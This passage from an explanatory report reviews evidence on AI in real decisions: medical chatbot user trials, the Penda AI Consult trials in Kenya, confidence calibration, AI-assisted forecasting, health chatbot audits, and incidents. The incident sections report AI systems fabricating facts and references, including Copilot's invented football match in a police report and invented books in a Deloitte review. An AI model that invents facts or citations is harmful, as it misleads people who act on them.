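Participants left out information the models needed, and the models failed to communicate their best suggestions. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants omitted relevant details from their first message, and only seven of them added more symptoms later. One participant with the symptoms of gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if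 they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

The scoring may explain some of the gap. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and participants' lists were short. This does not affect the course-of-action results, because everyone had to choose one option.

Bean and colleagues describe two participants who sent GPT-4o similar messages about a possible brain haemorrhage. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The difference was not necessarily random, because only one of them had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign that a doctor would probably have asked about.

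Neither standard tests nor simulated patients predicted these failures. On medical exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of the real participants. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients always or never chose the right course of action, whereas people varied much more.

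### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

A clinical tool can avoid some of these losses by reading the patient's record itself. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses one called AI Consult. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. As the officer fills in the record, GPT-4o checks the entries and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow marks a moderate concern that the officer may choose to read, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but need not follow.

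*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tool's introduction at 15 Penda clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. The abstract gives 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The table shows the results for March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

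| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits means that the error rate fell by about 7 percentage points. If this was a 12.7% relative reduction, the rate fell from about 57% to 49%. The physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where clinicians had the tool.

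The ratings have two weaknesses. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one. The more serious weakness is that the physicians saw only the notes, so they could not always distinguish better care from better note-taking, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill in missing notes.

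Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had answers from only about 39% of patients. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### What made clinicians act on the alerts

An earlier version of AI Consult gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda therefore made the new version run automatically, but it took several more changes to make the tool useful:

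- **Timing.** At first, the check ran when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to reverse it, so Penda moved the check to the moment the clinician finished each part of the record.
- **Thresholds.** Too many red alerts appeared for minor gaps in the patient's history. Penda rewrote the prompt with examples of what deserved each colour.
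- **Waiting.** Without a green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was on its way. Penda added the tick and later cut the average response time to under three seconds.

Clinicians often left red alerts unresolved at first. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one red alert, both among clinicians who could see the alerts and in the comparison group, where the tool ran invisibly. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and told them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their peers' rates. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

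The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 12.7% afterwards. GPT-4o remained the default model throughout, so a better model cannot explain the change. Coaching, practice and technical fixes may all have contributed. The rate of unresolved alerts is an imperfect target, because a clinician can clear an alert by changing the notes without changing the patient's care.

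### The randomised follow-up

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a larger test of patient outcomes. From April to July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned hospital transfer, or a harmful prescription. Six Kenyan family physicians judged these events without knowing which group the patient was in.

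Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were unevenly distributed across clinics. Pipeline clinic, for example, had 90 patients in the AI Consult group and 585 in the control group, while Kawangware had 329 and 24.

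The trial was large enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. The adjusted estimate was a smaller reduction of five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The result therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. A trial with the same design would need more than 30,000 patients to reliably detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%.

AI Consult did improve the records. The physicians reviewed notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness were about 70% higher with the tool. It had no clear effect on whether feverish patients received antibiotics or on the treatment of high blood pressure. Average spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, and running the model cost $0.04.

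Some benefits would barely affect the failure rate. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician who credited AI Consult with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant, which a specialist confirmed. Catching the defect could matter greatly to the family, but missing it might not cause a treatment failure within 14 days. One clinician's account is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

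The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may have already learned from the tool. Among clinicians who used the tool in the earlier study, the share of visits in which the first check came back red had fallen from 45% to 35%. If clinicians in the control group retained what they had learned after losing access, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

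### How people judge a model's confidence

People who use a chatbot usually see only its text, so they have to infer how confident it is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared these inferences with the models' token probabilities. In its experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

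Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were much worse calibrated than the models and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

The size of the calibration gap depends partly on which questions are asked. Steyvers and colleagues spread the questions roughly evenly over the models' confidence levels, so the test included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got 55% of them right. People used to a more reliable chatbot would naturally overestimate GPT-3.5 on such a test.

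In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People correctly took "I am not sure" as a sign of lower confidence than "I am sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of confidence, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

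Matching the wording to the model's token probabilities would reduce both gaps. Steyvers and colleagues showed this by selecting responses whose wording happened to match, so nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that worked this way. The models are long out of date, but the effect of length may well persist, since it depends more on readers than on models.

People disagree about what a visible confidence label means. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some chatbot users took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

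Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some versions had a confidence label, a percentage or a list of sources. These additions had only small effects on trust. On average, participants rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers 3.63, although one wrong answer gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the labels no longer affected trust. Each person saw only one answer, so the experiment could not show whether people learn to use a label that proves reliable over time.

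*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that general information about risks lowered people's trust in chatbots for health questions but did not make them more confident about deciding when to use one. Their average confidence was slightly lower, at 3.85 out of 5 compared with 3.97. More detailed information about uncertainty may not help much either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing uncertainty, from single tokens to the whole answer, and found no significant difference in people's confidence in the model's responses.

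### Over-reliance, under-reliance and handing over cases

People who know little about a subject tend to follow the model. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. This was reasonable, because when their answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Telling such users to be more sceptical would not have improved their answers unless it also helped them find the model's errors.

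For trained clinicians in the Kenyan trial, by contrast, ignoring good advice in red alerts was a much bigger problem than following bad advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases. The sample contained only red alerts, so it excluded cases in which a mistaken green tick reassured a clinician who had made an error.

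Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers. Researchers assessing such a feature need to report *f* and *r* separately, because averaging them could hide a gain in one and a loss in the other.

Another approach is guided deferral, in which a system handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a clinician. Like the abstention rules described earlier, it depends on discrimination, but it also depends on how well clinicians handle the difficult cases they receive. With AI Consult, a clinician decides every case, but its colours show how a deferral rule might perform. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended on red for diagnosis, 35% that ended on yellow and 21% that ended on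 green.

The widths of the confidence intervals suggest that about 11% of the rated visits ended on red for diagnosis, 47% on yellow and 42% on green. If Penda had sent only the red visits to a senior doctor, the doctor would have seen about a sixth of the diagnostic errors. Sending the yellow visits too would have covered about 70% of the errors, but the doctor would have had to review more than half of the visits. Letting the green visits go ahead without a clinician would be risky, since a fifth of them had a diagnostic error even with one. For treatment, the error rate in green visits was 34%.

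### Forecasting with a model's help

In trials with forecasters, researchers can score every decision against a real outcome. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with the help of a chatbot. One group's chatbot had instructions to follow the methods of superforecasters, and another's had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model that did not give forecasts. Both of the stronger chatbots improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group.

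Surprisingly, the deliberately flawed assistant helped about as much as the good one. One question had an extreme effect on the results, and without it the gains were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the flawed one. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the study does not isolate the reason for the improvement. People may have copied a better forecast, or talking through the question may have made them think harder.

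This study is now mainly of historical interest. When it appeared, it was unclear whether a model could help a human forecaster. By 2026, teams of bots scored about as well as teams of professionals in Metaculus's contests, so it is now just as important to ask whether a person improves the model's forecast.

Ming (2026) tested this in a small pilot with Polymarket questions, reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. Participants worked in teams of three, with or without a language model, but each gave their own forecasts. The table shows Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% scores 25.

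| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without a model | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Four models alone, average | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people who had a model averaged 13.6, only slightly better than those without one and much worse than the models alone. Ming emphasises the nine who reasoned back and forth with the model and says they matched or beat the market. Their average, however, was slightly worse than the market's. The nine also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives.

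These results are too weak to guide practice. Ming sorted people into the three styles afterwards, so better forecasters may have worked differently to begin with. Members of a team also discussed the same questions, so the nine people are not nine independent cases. The pilot excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, which is impossible and suggests an error in the data. Ming presents the findings as preliminary and is preparing a larger trial.

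Averaging separate human and model predictions does not always help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared predictions about the success of new ventures. Combining the best human expert's predictions with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, produced no improvement over the model alone. The experts and models never worked together, and the result might have been different if they had discussed the ventures.

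### How far the trials apply

Each design gives up some realism or some control. Bean and colleagues used imaginary patients, which let them randomise participants and check their answers. But the participants weren't in pain or afraid, and they had to describe symptoms they had only read about. A real patient can check where it hurts when the chatbot asks, but may explain the symptoms less clearly if frightened.

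The Kenyan studies involved real patients, but at a single private network of mostly urban clinics that had chosen to develop the tool. Before AI Consult, Penda had used simple computerised reminders and other measures to raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. This left less room for improvement than at an ordinary clinic, but an ordinary clinic might lack the staff to adjust alerts and coach clinicians. The follow-up trial excluded patients who needed emergency care, so it provides little evidence about the most urgent decisions.

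Another limitation is that the Oxford study and both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models give better advice in many tests, but this may not improve decisions much if people respond to the advice in the same way. In the first example in this section, raising the model's accuracy from 90% to 99% would increase the share of right decisions only from 64% to 69%. A newer model might also ask better questions or explain its advice more clearly, which would raise *f*, but only another trial with users could measure that.

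Penda's invisible mode is an inexpensive first step. A clinic can run a new model on current patients' records without showing anyone its alerts, then ask physicians whether the alerts were right. This would test the model under the clinic's own conditions before it could affect anyone's care. The clinic would still have to show the alerts to some clinicians to find out whether they act on them.

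## Audits and incident reports from deployed systems

Trials with users are expensive, and most products are released without them, so evidence about those products comes mainly from audits and incident reports. In an audit, researchers ask public products a fixed list of questions and grade the replies. This gives an error rate, but nobody acts on the answers. An incident report describes something that went wrong, including what the system produced and how people used it in a real decision, but it doesn't provide an error rate.

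### Where chatbots get their health information

Some clinics sell unproven stem cell treatments for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. Researchers in Canada tested six chatbots in five cities with questions about all three conditions, such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). Research institutions accounted for 49.1% of the links, for-profit treatment providers for 23.4%, and government and other public bodies for only 3.7%.

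| Chatbot | Links to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

The six rates average 19.6%, below the overall rate of 23.4%, so the chatbots that relied most on clinics also tended to supply more links. The rates don't measure the accuracy of the advice, because a chatbot can link to a clinic and still correctly state that its treatment is unproven.

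Of the for-profit links, 17.3% led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autism that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe that these clinics published pages about stem cells only to appear in search results. Such pages can make a chatbot's answers worse even if its weights stay the same.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a more blatant case involving hoax papers about an invented medical condition. The papers named a nonexistent university and included an explicit statement that they were made up. Within weeks, chatbots were citing the condition as real, even to users who had described their own symptoms.

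### Experts' grades for five chatbots

Houston (2026) reported in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, published in The Irish Times in June, that a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic". The chatbots and the figure match those in an audit that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published in BMJ Open in April. In February 2025, they asked each chatbot (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

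Two experts in each subject graded the answers, according to Patient Safety Learning. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without medical training to an ineffective treatment or to harm. HealthDay (2026) reports that of the 250 answers, 75 (30%) were somewhat problematic and 49 (19.6%) were highly problematic. Readers would have had little warning, since the chatbots used few caveats and declined only two questions.

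BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* reports that the form of the question had a large effect, with open-ended questions producing 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and they accept that this may overstate how common bad answers are. Suppose that 10% of the public's health questions are like theirs, and that half of the answers to these are problematic, compared with 5% of answers to all other questions. The overall rate would then be 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5%. An audit cannot measure the actual share of such questions, because only the developers know what people ask.

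BMJ Group also states that Grok gave more highly problematic answers than expected, "29/50; 58%". That number probably includes the somewhat problematic answers. If Grok had given 29 of the 49 highly problematic answers, the five chatbots would have differed clearly, but the audit found no significant difference overall. Grok did best in the Canadian audit, which counted links to clinics. The two results are compatible because a chatbot can avoid linking to clinics and still give poor advice.

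### Newer products

Tiller and colleagues tested versions that were old by the time most people read about them. PsyPost lists Grok 2, from August 2024, and a version of another chatbot from November 2022. Audits of newer products are smaller and give mixed results. In November 2026, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reported on 44 answers about a wrist injury. Eight, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none met the definition of potentially harmful advice.

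ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no such errors in that audit, but each answered only 11 questions. A chatbot that makes such errors in a fifth of its answers would still have about a 9% chance of making none in 11.

Newer models still produce fabricated references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided much of the problem by giving no specific references for 70% of the questions.

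### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man in whom bromide poisoning caused paranoia and hallucinations. He had no psychiatric history when he came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and he tried to escape. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal.

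The man had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and found advice only about reducing sodium. He decided to remove the chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

The doctors had no record of the patient's conversation with ChatGPT, so its exact answer is unknown. He recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors think the answer probably concerned uses such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its response included bromide. The response also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

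The most likely problem in this case is that the man was asking about food and received an answer suited to a question about chemistry. There was no check on the answer before he acted on it. Outdated information doesn't explain the error, since doctors had known for a century that bromide is poisonous. The man had also studied nutrition and planned the experiment himself, so he might have found bromide through an ordinary search.

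In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026. None suggested bromide, though Illingworth found their answers incomplete. This informal test suggests that chatbots have become less likely to suggest bromide, but it cannot recreate the original conversation.

### An invented football match

In October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on the safety of sports events, decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, largely because of disorder when the club played in Amsterdam in 2024. A later police report to the group stated that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

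Sir Andy Cooke, then the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, investigated. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists eight inaccuracies in the report. The table shows four of them.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match | Microsoft Copilot |
| 5,000 officers were deployed in Amsterdam | Dutch police deployed 1,200 | An assumption by the police |
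| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group | Unclear |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss | Unclear |

The invented match cannot have caused the ban, because the group made its decision on 16 October and the report that mentioned West Ham was for a meeting on 24 October. The error still mattered, because the group's chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" based on that report, and the ban stayed in place.

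Earlier AI output may also have influenced the decision. The Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. The police included some of the AI-derived information in a letter to the group on 10 October, six days before the decision. Cooke found that officers did not repeat the letter's erroneous claims when they briefed the group on 16 October, but that their commanders would have had those claims in mind when recommending the ban.

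Several checks failed. Some of the report's contents bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the report. The Safety Advisory Group did not challenge the evidence, although the events in Amsterdam were publicly documented. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the police, who were ready to believe bad reports about the visiting fans. Changed conditions do not explain the error about West Ham, because anyone could have looked up the 2023 fixtures.

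It took months to establish that Copilot was involved. In December, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee that the match came from "social media scraping". In January, he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The committee accepted that he had not known about the use of Copilot, because staff had used it without authorisation and had not told him at first. LBC reported that the force has since blocked access to Copilot. In August 2026, the police watchdog announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, who had left the post, and four others (IOPC, 2026).

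### Fabricated references in a government report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for people on unemployment benefits. An academic who read the published report found that it cited works that did not exist and alerted a journalist. According to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the report cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote, one of them on five pages. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and cited it to support a point about software design, although the article was about conditions on welfare payments. The report also quoted words that a judge never wrote (Fortune, 2025).

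Deloitte explained how this happened in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released. Near the end of the review, Deloitte staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool that ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, they supplied a full list of sources. If that list was accurate, the model invented books even though the correct titles were in its prompt.

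In its September letter, Deloitte said that staff had reviewed the output and caught some but not all of the errors. In October its chief executive apologised to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The department had agreed to the use of an AI tool only for analysing computer code. So the task was the new condition here, while the facts about Crawford's books had not changed.

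The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte issued a corrected report in September 2025, and the department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that another corrected version replaced it in February 2026.

Deloitte maintains that the errors did not affect its findings. This may be true, since staff completed the citations after the analysis. But if removing a source does not change a finding, the finding was probably not based on that source, and a reader who relied on the footnotes would have been misled about what the advice was based on.

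### The strike on a school in Minab

Sometimes investigators cannot establish whether a language model contributed to an incident. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The American military was using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

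Outdated intelligence would be a clear case of changed conditions, but it could also have misled a person working from a paper file. To learn whether Claude contributed, investigators would need to know what information it received, what it produced and who read it. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Until such records are public, any claim that Minab was or was not a language model failure would be a guess.

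### Missing denominators and publicity bias

One well-documented incident can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. After the Deloitte case, for example, an organisation cannot assume that trained staff reviewing a model's output will catch invented sources. But calculating a failure rate from incidents also requires knowing how often people used the system.

*The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. If one in ten million of them came to serious harm each week, there would be about 1,200 cases a year. A single published poisoning is consistent with that rate or a much lower one. Doctors may not ask patients about chatbots, and the man with bromide poisoning at first said he was taking nothing.

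The incidents that become public are also unusual. A government contract and an away-fan ban that the prime minister criticised both attract journalists. An invented match or book is easy to expose because anyone can check a fixture list or ask the supposed author. A badly calibrated forecast cannot be checked this way, and a hospital manager who relied on one may blame an unexpected surge in patients on bad luck. Incident records therefore probably overstate how common invented facts are relative to badly calibrated forecasts.

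It is also hard to tell whether people would have done better without the model. Staff could introduce errors without Copilot, as the police report's figure of 5,000 officers shows. Dutch police say they had mentioned that number to the force, but about a match in Paris. In the Canadian audit's case, an ordinary web search for stem cells and autism might also have led to many clinics. The Oxford trial could compare chatbots with people's usual methods only because it had a control group.

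A hospital can avoid some of these problems in its own records by logging every use of an assistant, including those that cause no trouble, and asking doctors to review a random sample. Serious errors in 6 of 200 cases would give a rate of 3%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 6%. Doctors could compare this with the error rate in a sample of decisions made without the assistant, provided the cases were alike. The log should also record the model's version and the full conversation, which the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning did not have.
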